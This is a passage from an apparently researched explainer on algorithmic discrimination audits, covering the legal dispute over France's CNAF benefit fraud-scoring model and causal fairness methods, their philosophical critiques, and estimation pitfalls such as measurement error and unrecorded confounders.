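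Suppose a household has a 10% risk, which is odds of 1 to 9. Receiving more than €250 a month in in-work benefit would multiply its odds by 2.7 and raise the risk to 23%. A child over 19 at home would multiply the odds by another 1.5 and bring the risk to 31%.

The agency had a better source of labels than Amsterdam did. Its staff had checked 12,000 randomly chosen files, so it knew how often overpayments occurred even among people it would not normally suspect. The table gives some of the odds ratios for the period before CNAF began filling in income declarations automatically. It also gives the share of households in the random sample that had a large overpayment, which was 18% overall.

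| Household | Odds ratio | Had a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 42% |
| Income support above €560 a month | 1.8 | 37% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 32% |
| Partner without a job | 1.3 | 29% |
| Family allowance above €525 a month | 0.8 | 29% |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 4% |

#### What the weights showed

The weights showed that CNAF had excluded sex, nationality and address, and that no disability benefit remained in the final model. They also confirmed that the model raises the scores of households on certain benefits and lowers those of people with higher incomes.

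French law protects people from discrimination based on family situation and economic vulnerability. The claimants therefore argue in La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) that every odds ratio above 1 on such a characteristic is direct discrimination. CNAF replies that it needs these facts to calculate benefits, and that economic inputs are unavoidable because many benefits depend on income. The claimants answer that using a fact to calculate someone's benefit differs from using it to decide whom to investigate.

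Even published weights are easy to misread. The odds ratio for a large family allowance is below 1, yet 29% of the households receiving one had a large overpayment, well above the average. The odds ratio only compares households that are the same on every other input, and households with a large family allowance tend to have other characteristics that raise their scores.

The weight for child maintenance payments is also misleading. It has an odds ratio of 1.9, which La Quadrature du Net treats as evidence of discrimination based on family situation. But the same weight applies to people who declared that they received maintenance and people who declared that they did not, who together make up 55% of the sample. The input may mostly identify people who have to file quarterly income declarations.

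#### What they could not show

No one could tell from the weights how often the model gives high scores to single mothers or foreigners, because neither sex nor nationality is an input. In October 2025, CNAF's statistics department compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with all households. According to La Quadrature du Net, which obtained the study, single parents, especially single mothers, were over-represented under both the old model and the new one. So were couples with at least one foreign partner and households in which the main recipient or their partner came from outside the EU. The filing doesn't give the size of these differences.

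CNAF disputes that the study is reliable evidence of discrimination. La Quadrature du Net points out that the study covered every recipient in 2024, so sampling error can't explain the results. CNAF also says that inspectors choose which files to check and don't simply follow the scores. But according to CNAF ethics committee minutes quoted by La Quadrature du Net, inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1%. Score-based checks made up less than 1% of all CNAF checks in 2024, but 46% of on-site checks.

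Over-representation alone does not show whether the model wrongly targets these groups. An auditor would need to compare how often high-scoring single mothers and other high-scoring households turn out to have been paid correctly. CNAF could start with its 12,000 random checks, although only about 600 of those files would fall in the top 5%. Its note contains no error rates by group. CNAF argues that the aim of correcting payments justifies the differences, but accepts that a full evaluation requires data from actual use. It plans to track which groups inspectors check and how many checks find an overpayment, and to compare the model's results with random selection.

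The court may rule before those results are available. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, submitted observations that the coalition says confirmed the discrimination. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026. The written phase was due to close at the end of that month, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring. CNAF (2025) had already noted in its ethics committee's minutes a warning that a debate about replacing the score with random checks would be hard to avoid.

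## How do causal methods define discrimination?

Causal methods define discrimination by how a gap between groups arose. Counting the people a score affects can reveal the gap but can't explain it. An auditor who uses causal methods asks whether a decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group, and through which causal paths group membership influenced it.

Courts sometimes ask a similar question. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics, cites the ruling in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* in support of his theory, according to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019). The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". This question is hard to answer because it requires deciding what "everything else" includes.

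### Berkeley's admissions as a causal graph

The usual example is a 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) recount in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that the university had accepted 44% of the men who applied and only 35% of the women. But within departments the gap vanished, and women were sometimes accepted at a slightly higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

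A causal graph of this case has three variables and three arrows:

- sex → department
- department → admission
- sex → admission

An arrow means that one variable may directly affect another. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one, because it rules out a direct effect. This graph also leaves out any unrecorded factors, such as school grades, that might affect both where people apply and whether they get in.

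*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a simplified university to show that very different admissions policies can produce the same overall gap. In both versions of the example, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science, and everyone else applies to arts and humanities.

| Chance of admission | University ignores sex | University ignores department |
|---|---|---|
| Men, science | 80% | 24% |
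| Men, arts and humanities | 10% | 24% |
| Women, science | 80% | 10% |
| Women, arts and humanities | 10% | 10% |
| All men | 59% | 24% |
| All women | 45% | 10% |
| Gap | 14 points | 14 points |

An auditor with admission rates for each department could easily tell these two universities apart. Telling them apart would be much harder if the university also considered something nobody had recorded.

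### Interventions and counterfactuals

To calculate effects, an auditor needs an equation for each variable that has at least one arrow pointing to it. The inputs are the variables those arrows come from, along with background factors outside the graph. A set of such equations is a structural causal model. For the university that ignores sex, they are:

science = 1 if u₁ < 0.5 + 0.2 × male, otherwise 0

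admitted = 1 if u₂ < 0.1 + 0.7 × science, otherwise 0

Here u₁ and u₂ are the background factors, random numbers between 0 and 1 that stand for everything else about the applicant that matters. Plečko and Bareinboim interpret u₁ as the applicant's inclination towards science and u₂ as the impression the applicant makes at interview. Lower numbers are more favourable.

An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. If the university made everyone apply to science, the first equation would become "science = 1", and 80% of all applicants would get in. Pearl writes this as do(science = 1). In general, an auditor can't get the same answer by looking only at people who chose science, because they may differ from other applicants in ways that also affect admission.

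A counterfactual applies an intervention to a particular person while keeping that person's background factors fixed. For example, a woman with u₁ = 0.6 and u₂ = 0.5 applies to arts and humanities because u₁ is above the first threshold of 0.5, and the university rejects her because u₂ is above the second threshold of 0.1. If she had been a man, the first threshold would have been 0.7, so she would have applied to science. The second threshold would then have been 0.8, and she would have been admitted.

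So she would have been admitted if she had been a man, even though the university ignores sex. If the university had believed she was a man but she had still applied to arts and humanities, it would have rejected her anyway. Whether it discriminated against her depends on which comparison is right.

### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, choose the first comparison. They call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Formally:

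P(Ŷ(x′) = y | X = x, V = v) = P(Ŷ(x) = y | X = x, V = v)

X is the protected attribute, V is everything else recorded about the person, and Ŷ(x′) is the prediction the person would have received in group x′. The comparison holds background factors fixed, but facts in V can change if the attribute affects them. For example, Kusner and colleagues predict law students' first-year grades from their college grades and entrance exam scores. If race affects exam scores, a model that uses those scores can violate counterfactual fairness even if race is not an input.

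Path-specific fairness is more permissive, because it lets the attribute influence the decision along some routes but not others. In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022), race affects applicants' educational opportunities before college. Those opportunities affect test scores partly by changing how well prepared applicants are for college, and partly in ways unrelated to preparation, such as access to test coaching.

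A college might accept that race influences admission through preparation but not through coaching. To test the coaching path alone, an auditor recalculates each applicant's test score, keeping their actual preparation but using the coaching they would have had as a member of another race. The auditor then applies the admission rule to the new scores. The rule is fair along this path if the expected share of applicants it admits stays the same.

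Other causal definitions change the decision instead of the attribute. For example, counterfactual equalized odds requires a college to admit the same share of applicants from each race among those who would graduate if admitted, and the same share from each race among those who would not. This resembles the comparison of error rates between groups C and D, but it includes rejected applicants, whose results nobody can observe.

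### Three routes from group to decision

Drawing every arrow is difficult when a lender records dozens of facts about each applicant. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore sort the variables into four groups, in what they call the standard fairness model:

- X, the protected attribute
- Z, the confounders, which are associated with the attribute although it doesn't cause them, and which affect the outcome
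- W, the mediators, which the attribute may affect and which in turn affect the outcome
- Y, the outcome, such as a loan decision

The attribute can then be connected to the outcome directly, through the mediators, or through the confounders. An auditor doesn't need to work out how the mediators affect one another or how the confounders do, but must assume that no unrecorded factor creates further connections between the four groups.

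For two groups, x₀ and x₁, the three effects are:

direct = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀) − P(Y(x₀) | x₀)

indirect = P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀) − P(Y(x₁) | x₀)

spurious = P(Y(x₁) | x₀) − P(Y(x₁) | x₁)

P(Y(x₁) | x₀) is the chance that members of x₀ would have received the favourable decision if they had belonged to x₁. In P(Y(x₁, W(x₀)) | x₀), the decision-maker treats them as members of x₁, but their mediators stay as they are. Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim showed in 2018 that the group gap is:

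P(Y | x₁) − P(Y | x₀) = direct − indirect − spurious

When the three definitions are substituted, the middle terms cancel and only the gap is left. The indirect and spurious effects have minus signs because they are measured in the opposite direction, from x₁ to x₀. With their signs reversed, they add to the direct effect.

#### The lender's 31 points

For the invented lender, let x₀ be group B and x₁ be group A. The job record is the only mediator, and there are no confounders. The approval rates in the formulas are then:

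| | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| B's applicants as they are | 38% |
| B's applicants if the lender treated them as A but their job records stayed the same | 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 20% = 48% |
| B's applicants if they had belonged to A and had the job records that go with it | 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69% |
| A's applicants as they are | 69% |

The direct effect is 48 − 38 = 10 points, the indirect effect is 48 − 69 = −21 points, and the spurious effect is 69 − 69 = 0. The gap is therefore 10 + 21 + 0 = 31 points.

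An auditor who reads the lender's formula gets the same 10 and 21. The causal version adds the claim that the job records differ because belonging to B makes a steady record less likely. The lender's table can't confirm this. Suppose that a steady record depends only on age, and that B's applicants happen to be younger. A member of B who had belonged to A instead would be just as young and have the same job record. The two groups' approval rates would be unchanged, but the third row of the table would be 48%, the indirect effect would be zero, and the 21 points would be spurious.

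The lender's direct effect is 10 points for applicants with and without a steady record. When effects differ between applicants, an average can hide them. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical start-up that is 20 points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. Half the applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero. Among young applicants, the effect is 20 points against women. Averaged over only the women who applied, more than half of whom are young, it is 3.6 points against women. If the graph is correct, a nonzero direct effect means that the attribute enters the decision, but an average of zero doesn't rule this out.

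### Is the job record a legitimate criterion?

Plečko and Bareinboim link the direct effect to disparate treatment, and the indirect and spurious effects to disparate impact. The match is approximate, because disparate treatment depends on motive. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also point out that Title VII covers decisions in which sex was one motivating factor among several. The lender would still find it hard to defend the 10 points, because they come from a penalty for belonging to B.

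The 21 points depend on whether the lender may use job records. In a later paper, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) ask the auditor to list the routes that business necessity excuses. If it excuses none, a fair model must produce equal rates for both groups. If it excuses them all, the model only has to be equally well calibrated for both. These two standards conflict whenever the groups' real outcomes differ, and the list determines where between them the auditor's standard falls.

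They also argue for limiting an excuse, so that an attribute's effect on a prediction along an excused route matches its effect on the real outcome along the same route. Suppose the lender's formula is meant to predict repayment, and a steady job record really raises the chance of repaying by 50 points, not the 70 points the formula gives it. The groups' shares with a steady record differ by 30 points, so job records account for a 15-point difference in repayment (0.5 × 30) but a 21-point difference in the predictions (0.7 × 30). Business necessity would then excuse 15 of the 21 points, and the lender would have to explain the other six.

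Repayment records could show how large the excused part is, but not whether to excuse it. A steady job record may predict repayment well, yet using it may carry local employers' discrimination into lending decisions. Some people will think the lender is entitled to use accurate information, while others will think B's members shouldn't be harmed a second time by the same discrimination.

Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, most of whom work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, call the demand for fair algorithms nearly meaningless until society makes choices like this one (*Fair Enough?*, 2023). They list objective justification among the open questions.

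An auditor can avoid part of the problem by asking whether the model made discrimination worse. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) proposes comparing the total effect of a protected attribute on a model's decisions with its total effect on the earlier human decisions. The total effect combines the direct and indirect routes, and for the lender it is 31 points. If loan officers had previously produced a total effect of 25 points, the model would have added six. This could help a court decide whether the lender is responsible for introducing the model, although the original 25 points might also be unlawful.

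### Can anyone switch a person's race?

All these calculations require the auditor to imagine changing someone's group and work out what would follow. Many statisticians doubt that this makes sense for race or sex because no experimenter can assign them, a view they summarize as "no causation without manipulation".

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes a more radical objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), arguing that the causal model of discrimination is wrong, and that the difficulty of manipulating race is not the main reason. On this view, calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it. Establishing discrimination requires an account of the social practices that make up a racial category and a moral theory of how people in that category ought to be treated, so finding a causal effect is not enough.

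#### What makes up a category

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann develop the objection by examining modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph stands for a separate mechanism, which an analyst can change without changing the others. Under this assumption, an auditor can change an applicant's sex and hold the department fixed.

They compare sex with being Catholic. An analyst could draw arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility, then estimate the direct effect of being Catholic with those two held fixed. The data might even contain suitable cases, since some Catholics skip Mass. But attending Mass and believing in papal infallibility are part of what Catholicism is. Under this graph, if every Catholic attended a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would still be the same category with the same other effects, which is absurd.

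They think sex is similar. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a society is that people expect men to do mathematics and steer women elsewhere. Choice of department is then partly a component of sex as a social category, so modeling it only as an effect of sex is a mistake.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also give the example of a university that rejects people with attached earlobes. The policy would be irrational and unkind, but it wouldn't be wrong in the way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social significance. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and into less valued careers, rejecting them would be much more serious. So the direct effect of sex is objectionable largely because of everything shown in the graph as indirect effects. They conclude that separating the two has little moral justification.

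In the lender's town, being turned away from steady jobs may be part of what it means to belong to B. If so, the lender's penalty and the employers' refusals both help make B the kind of group it is, so the 10 points cannot be treated as the lender's wrong and the 21 points as a separate fact about applicants.

#### Which other person?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what race would have to be for an analyst to switch a person's race. They consider three views. If races don't exist, there is nothing to switch. If race is a product of history and power, an analyst can't detach it from one person and replace it. The switch looks straightforward only if race is a biological trait, a view they regard as scientifically outdated.

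They also argue that the comparison is too vague. If a bank denies a mortgage to Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000, the claim that she would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000 is fairly clear. But it is unclear whether she would have the same parents, neighbourhood and salary if she had not been Latina. Different answers describe different people, and the bank might have approved some of them and rejected others.

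In defining counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues hold only a person's background factors fixed, and let grades and test scores change if race affects them. Kasirzadeh and Smart are less accurate when they describe it as holding everything about a person fixed except race. But the difficulty remains, because the analyst still has to decide which facts about Nora belong to the background and would have been the same whatever her race.

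The objection also applies to path-specific methods. As noted in another essay in Phenomenal World (2019), an analyst who uses them still starts by changing the value of race at the top of the causal diagram, and then sorts the effects of that change into fair and unfair.

### Studying the race that someone perceives

One reply is that an effect can be well defined even if nobody could produce it. Plečko and Bareinboim accept that no one intends to change a person's race, but argue that once an analyst has written down the equations, the result of changing it can be calculated. They are right that it can be calculated, but that doesn't show that the equations describe anything real. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare such calculations to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule and asking how the water will behave. Removing the atom leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties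 from water.

Greiner and Rubin (2011) offer a more practical reply in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*. They propose studying the race a decision-maker perceives instead of the race a person has. Researchers can change a perception, for example by putting a different name on a job application. Audit studies of employers already do this, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes them as widely considered a gold standard for detecting discrimination.

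Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Everything that happened to the person before then, including any effects of race on their schooling or career, is held fixed.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, apply this to prosecutors. A police officer arrests someone and writes a report, and a prosecutor reads the report and decides whether to bring charges. One can imagine editing the report so that it describes the same person as Black or as White. The effect of perceived race on the prosecutor's decision is then:

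E[Y(Black) − Y(White) | arrested]

Y(Black) is 1 if the prosecutor would charge the person after reading that they are Black, and 0 otherwise. The arrest comes after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. Researchers can therefore study discrimination by the prosecutor even if the officer also discriminated. Others have run experiments close to the imagined one: one team hid suspects' race in reports that prosecutors used for real decisions, and another varied it in hypothetical cases. Without an experiment, researchers have to compare arrests with similar case files, which works only if the files contain everything relevant that the prosecutor saw.

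This definition is clear, but it addresses a narrower question. Suppose officers arrest Black people on weaker grounds and exaggerate in their reports, and the prosecutor follows every report exactly. Perceived race then has no effect on the prosecutor's decisions, even though Black people face more unjustified charges.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, also doubt that perceived race is as easy to isolate as it seems. They argue that perceptions of a person's race and of their other features often depend on each other. If a recruiter hears the same tone of voice as confident in a White man and aggressive in a Black man, it is unclear which perceived tone the researcher should hold fixed. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, offer a possible answer, which is to break race down into elements and study those that researchers can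 vary, such as a racial cue. An experiment that changes only the name on an application measures the effect of that name, which may not be the same as the effect of race.

#### How much of the objection applies to a model

Many of these difficulties disappear when a formula makes the decision. The lender's model takes the applicant's group as an input, so an auditor can change it from B to A, keep the job record the same and see the chance of approval rise by 10 points. The auditor needs no theory of what race is to run this test, and the result is strong evidence that the lender treats members of B differently.

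The same test on the refitted blind model gives zero, because that model has no race entry to change. The 22-point gap in its approvals arises entirely through job records, so testing perceived race instead of actual race shows no effect even though the gap remains. The critics' objection is strongest here. An auditor can't call those 22 points an effect of belonging to B without an account of how membership shapes people's working lives, which the lender's records don't contain.

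An auditor can make a more modest claim without switching anyone's group. Under the lender's original formula, B's approval rate would rise by 21 points if steady work records were as common among its applicants as among A's. This claim is about jobs, which people can gain and lose. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could reply that B would be a different kind of group in a town where its members found steady work as easily as A's, and that the lender might then use a different formula. That is a good reason to distrust the figure as a forecast, but it still describes the current formula.

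The critics are less helpful on what to do instead. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want diagrams that show which social practices make up a category, so that people can debate which ways of acting on those practices are wrong. They accept that acting on such a practice isn't always discrimination. But an auditor can't use their proposal to decide how much of a 31-point gap to object to.

### When a definition becomes a rule

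Besides measuring these effects, a developer could train a model to satisfy a causal definition of fairness. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that this usually leads to much worse decisions, even by the standards of people who want more diversity.

In their main example, a college has a fixed number of places and sees each applicant's race and test score. Everyone involved wants more students who will graduate, and everyone either favours or is neutral about admitting more students from an underrepresented group. They may disagree about how much diversity is worth. The value of admitting an applicant with recorded facts x is:

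u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if in the underrepresented group, otherwise 0)

The weight λ is zero for someone who cares only about graduation and larger for someone who cares more about diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if, without adding places, the college could adopt another policy that all of these people would prefer.

The first theorem covers counterfactual equalized odds and path-specific fairness, which includes counterfactual fairness as a special case. Under fairly mild conditions, and for almost every possible population of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these definitions is strongly Pareto dominated. In a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants, the college could always have had both more graduates and more students from the underrepresented group by dropping the fairness requirement.

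#### Why fairness can require a lottery

The second theorem is more surprising. In the college example, counterfactual fairness and the path-specific rule against the influence of coaching both require the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their test score.

To see why, take the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Under the definition, this chance must equal the average chance of all the people the applicant might have been in the other group. None of them can have a higher chance, so they must all have the same chance as the applicant. If the applicant might have had any test score in the other group, this includes everyone in that group. Each remaining member of the applicant's own group must also match an average over the other group, so everyone in the pool must have the same chance of admission.

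Counterfactual fairness would bar the lender from using the job record at all if some people who lack a steady record in one group would have had one in the other. To make the same 1,070 loans, the lender would have to give all 2,000 applicants a 53.5% chance. B would get about 535 loans instead of 380. If people with steady records repay more often, the lender could make the same number of loans to each group and have more of them repaid by lending first to those with steady records. But that would hold B to a lower standard, so it would probably count as disparate treatment.

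The lottery result has exceptions. If belonging to another race would change every applicant's test score by the same amount, the college could satisfy the definition by setting cutoffs for each race that differ by that amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are unlikely. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could select by age alone, but that would hardly be better than a lottery. A rule that forbids only the direct effect doesn't lead to a lottery, because a person's job record or test score stays the same when only the direct route changes. The lender's blind model satisfies such a rule.

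The theorems also assume that people judge a policy by who gets in and who graduates. Someone who believes it is wrong in itself to let race influence admissions through test scores could prefer the lottery, even though it means fewer graduates and less diversity, and the proofs don't show that they are mistaken.

The effects are still just as useful as measurements. An auditor who finds that 21 of the lender's 31 points come through job records can ask the lender to justify them. The problem arises from forcing an effect to zero, which can require a decision-maker to ignore nearly everything it knows about applicants.

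## How are causal effects estimated, and how far can they be trusted?

An auditor who can query the lender's model can measure the direct effect of group on its decisions, without having to estimate it, by changing an applicant's group from B to A. Many auditors have only records of past decisions, which don't show how the lender would have treated the same applicants as members of the other group. They have to estimate this from the records using assumptions, and the estimate is only as reliable as those assumptions.

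### What the auditor has to assume

An effect is identified if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. In the standard fairness model, with attribute X, confounders Z, mediators W and outcome Y, the direct effect is identified under three conditions:

- Among people with the same confounders, group membership is unrelated to any unrecorded factor that affects the mediators or the decision.
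- Among people with the same group and confounders, the mediators are unrelated to any unrecorded factor that affects the decision.
- Wherever one group has members with some combination of confounders and mediators, the other group does too. Statisticians call this overlap.

The direct effect for members of x₀ is then a sum over all these combinations:

direct = Σ [P(Y | x₁, z, w) − P(Y | x₀, z, w)] × P(z, w | x₀)

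To see why, we can divide B's applicants into cells with the same confounders and mediators. The auditor wants to know how often the lender would have approved the people in each cell if it had treated them as A. By assumption, A's applicants in the same cell don't differ from them in any unrecorded way that matters, so the auditor can use A's actual approval rate. The auditor then averages the differences between the two groups' approval rates, weighting each cell by its share of B's applicants. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal proof for effects averaged over both groups.

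The invented lender has two cells and no confounders. The formula gives 0.4 × (90 − 80) + 0.6 × (20 − 10) = 10 points, which matches the penalty in the lender's own formula.

For the indirect effect, the auditor also needs the approval rate B would have had with the mediators that go with belonging to A:

P(Y(x₁) | x₀) = Σ P(Y | x₁, z, w) × P(w | x₁, z) × P(z | x₀)

This keeps B's confounders but replaces its mediators with those of A's members who have the same confounders. For the lender it gives 69%.

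### Regression, weighting and doubly robust estimates

An auditor can do this by hand when there are only two cells, but with dozens of recorded facts, most cells contain one person or nobody, so the auditor has to fit models. Three common methods estimate the approval rate (48% here) that B's applicants would have had if the lender had treated them as A applicants.

With **regression**, the auditor fits a model that predicts approval from group and job record, then applies it to B's applicants with their group changed to A. The model predicts a 90% approval rate for the 400 with a steady job record and 20% for the other 600, or 480 approvals in all.

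With **weighting**, the auditor uses A's actual decisions but counts some applicants more than others, so that A's job records match B's. Each of A's 700 applicants with a steady record counts as 400/700 of a person, and each of the other 300 counts as two people. The weighted number of approvals is 630 × 400/700 + 60 × 2 = 480. When A has very few applicants of a type common in B, each of them gets a very large weight, and a few decisions can determine the result.

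**Doubly robust estimation** starts with the regression estimate and corrects it by the weighted average of the regression's errors on A. Suppose the regression predicts 30% approval for A's applicants without a steady record, when the actual rate is 20%. Its estimate for B is then 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 30 = 54%. The 10-point error applies to 300 of A's applicants, who each count double, so the weighted average error is 10 × 600/1,000 = 6 points. Subtracting this returns the estimate to 48%.

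If the regression is right, its errors average zero in each cell, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The doubly robust estimate therefore needs only one of the two models to be correct. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. With the same faulty regression and a weight of 1 for everyone, the lender's estimate would be 51%. Plečko and Bareinboim note that doubly robust estimates are more complicated when the auditor wants to separate direct and indirect effects, because the calculation must also account for how the mediators depend on the group.

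The lender's 10-point direct effect has a margin of error of about 3.6 points from chance alone. More applications would shrink this margin but wouldn't make any of the three conditions true.

These calculations compare two groups, but age doesn't divide naturally into two. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers how fast a prediction changes with age along each route.

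### When the job record is wrong

Even a perfect method gives the wrong answer if the auditor's data contain mistakes. Suppose the lender decides using correct job records, but the auditor's copy is wrong for 10% of people in each group, whatever their true record or the lender's decision.

| In the auditor's copy | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as steady | 660 | 420 |
| Truly steady, listed as steady | 630 | 360 |
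| Approved, listed as steady | 573 (86.8%) | 294 (70.0%) |
| Listed as not steady | 340 | 580 |
| Truly steady, listed as not steady | 70 | 40 |
| Approved, listed as not steady | 117 (34.4%) | 86 (14.8%) |

For example, 630 of A's 700 applicants with a steady record are still listed as having one, and 30 of A's other 300 applicants are wrongly listed as having one. The lender approved 90% of the 630 and 20% of the 30, or 567 + 6 = 573 applicants.

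The formula now gives a direct effect of 0.42 × (86.8 − 70.0) + 0.58 × (34.4 − 14.8) = 18.4 points, although the true effect is 10. The indirect effect falls from 21 points to 12.6. The error is large because a steady record is more common in A. Among applicants listed as not steady, 21% of A's and 7% of B's really have a steady record. The auditor treats these applicants as alike, but the lender knows that more of the A's have steady records, and approves them more often.

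The same mistakes would make the blind lender, which never receives the group, appear to penalise B by about 9 points. If the copy were wrong half the time, controlling for it would remove none of the original lender's 31-point gap, and the whole gap would look direct.

Errors can also hide discrimination. If the copy's only error were that it missed a tenth of B's steady records, the estimated direct effect would be 7 points instead of 10.

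An auditor can correct for this by checking a sample of records against their source to find the error rate. If that rate is 10% for everyone, and s is the true number of A's approved applicants with a steady record, then 0.9s + 0.1(690 − s) = 573. This gives s = 630, as in the lender's own table. The correction fails if mistakes are more common among refused applicants than approved ones, so the sample should include enough of both.

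### Who draws the graph?

The formulas also depend on which variables the auditor treats as mediators and which as confounders. That choice determines whether the 21 points that come through the lender's job record count as indirect or spurious, and the auditor can't tell from the lender's table which choice is right.

Auditors can ask experts to draw the causal graph, or use a causal discovery algorithm to infer it from the data. Some of these algorithms test which variables become unrelated once others are held fixed, and draw arrows to match. Others search for the graph that fits the data best without being too complicated. However, different graphs can imply exactly the same associations. For example, if schooling affects job type and job type affects income, the data could show the same associations as if income affected job type and job type affected schooling.

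Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, tested causal discovery algorithms on simulated data with six variables and a known graph. With 100,000 cases, three algorithms got four arrows right but could not determine the direction of three others, and more data would not have helped. A fourth algorithm, LiNGAM, always chooses a direction, but its method only works if the random variation in the data doesn't follow a bell curve. It got the graph right when this condition was met and wrong when it wasn't.

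They then tried four algorithms on the Adult data set, which contains US census records for 32,561 people, to measure the effect of sex on earning more than $50,000. One algorithm produced a graph with an arrow from sex to income, and the other three did not. Anyone using one of those three graphs would report a direct effect of zero, however large the remaining gap between men and women.

The algorithms also failed to determine the direction of the arrow between sex and age. In one graph, the total effect was 19.6 points if the arrow ran from sex to age and 15.7 points if it ran the other way. In two other graphs, the effect through age and marital status, which the researchers regarded as discriminatory, ranged from almost nothing to 18 points depending on the directions of two undirected arrows. In the COMPAS data, an indirect effect of race changed sign depending on how a similar ambiguity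 was resolved.

An arrow between sex and age makes little sense in either direction, since neither causes the other. They may be associated in these data because of who was surveyed. The researchers told the algorithms only which variables came earlier in time. An expert could have excluded some of these graphs, but experts make mistakes and don't have time to draw a graph for every data set. Binkyte and colleagues, in their paper on causal audits in law, see promise in combining language models with discovery algorithms. A language model could probably reject an arrow from age to sex. It might be less helpful with harder questions, such as whether occupation explains a pay gap or is part of the discrimination, because even people who know the facts disagree about them.

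Auditors should at least calculate the direct effect under every causal graph they consider plausible. If the estimates all fall between 8 and 12 points, the choice of graph hardly matters.

### Causes that nobody recorded

An auditor who doesn't know applicants' debts could misestimate the direct effect even if the lender's records are accurate. Suppose 75% of A and 25% of B have low debt, whatever their job record, and low debt raises the chance of approval by 20 points. A lender that used job records and debt, but never the group, could then produce exactly the approval rates in the original table. Among A's applicants with a steady record, it would approve 95% of those with low debt and 75% of the rest, which averages 90%. For B, the same rule gives 80%. The auditor would estimate a direct effect of 10 points when the true effect is zero.

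The auditor can't rule this out without data on debt, but can work out how strong the hidden factor would have to be. In this simple case, its contribution is its effect on approval multiplied by the difference between the groups' shares:

contribution = 20 points × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 points

A factor that raises the chance of approval by 50 percentage points would also explain the whole gap if the shares differed by 20 points. If the shares differed by only 5 points, no factor could explain the whole gap, because even one that decided every application would account for only 5 points of it.

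In sensitivity analysis, the analyst assumes a hidden factor of a given strength, recalculates the effect, and repeats this with stronger factors until the effect disappears. Experts then judge whether a factor that strong is plausible. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces the method back at least to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer.

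#### Testing a model that is supposed to be fair

Kilbertus and colleagues adapted this to models built to satisfy counterfactual fairness. One such model predicts law students' first-year grades using only the parts of their college grades and admission test scores that race does not account for. Its developers assume that these two parts are unrelated, but something unrecorded might affect both. In that case, they may have misjudged how race influences test scores, and the model may still depend on race.

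The researchers set a limit on how strongly the leftover parts could be correlated and calculated the most the model's predictions could change if a student's race were different. Unfairness rose quickly with even a slight correlation, changed slowly over most of the range, and rose again near the end. They suspect that the first rise comes from a flaw in the model's equations and the last from numerical problems, so the exact shape of the curve means little.

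The supposedly fair model seemed fairer than an ordinary model and a blind one at every level of correlation, and also in data from a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison is not like for like, because the researchers scored the ordinary and blind models by how far their predictions were from the supposedly fair model's, not by what would happen if someone's race changed.

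#### Error rates are fragile too

Measures simpler than causal effects also depend on assumptions about the data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examined three problems in 14 data sets commonly used in fairness research. Two are wrong labels and missing outcomes, which also affected the hospital algorithm and the lender's repayment records. The third is that an organisation's other policies can change the outcome. If a bank charges group B higher interest, more of B's borrowers will default, and the bank's records will make B look riskier. Every data set had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

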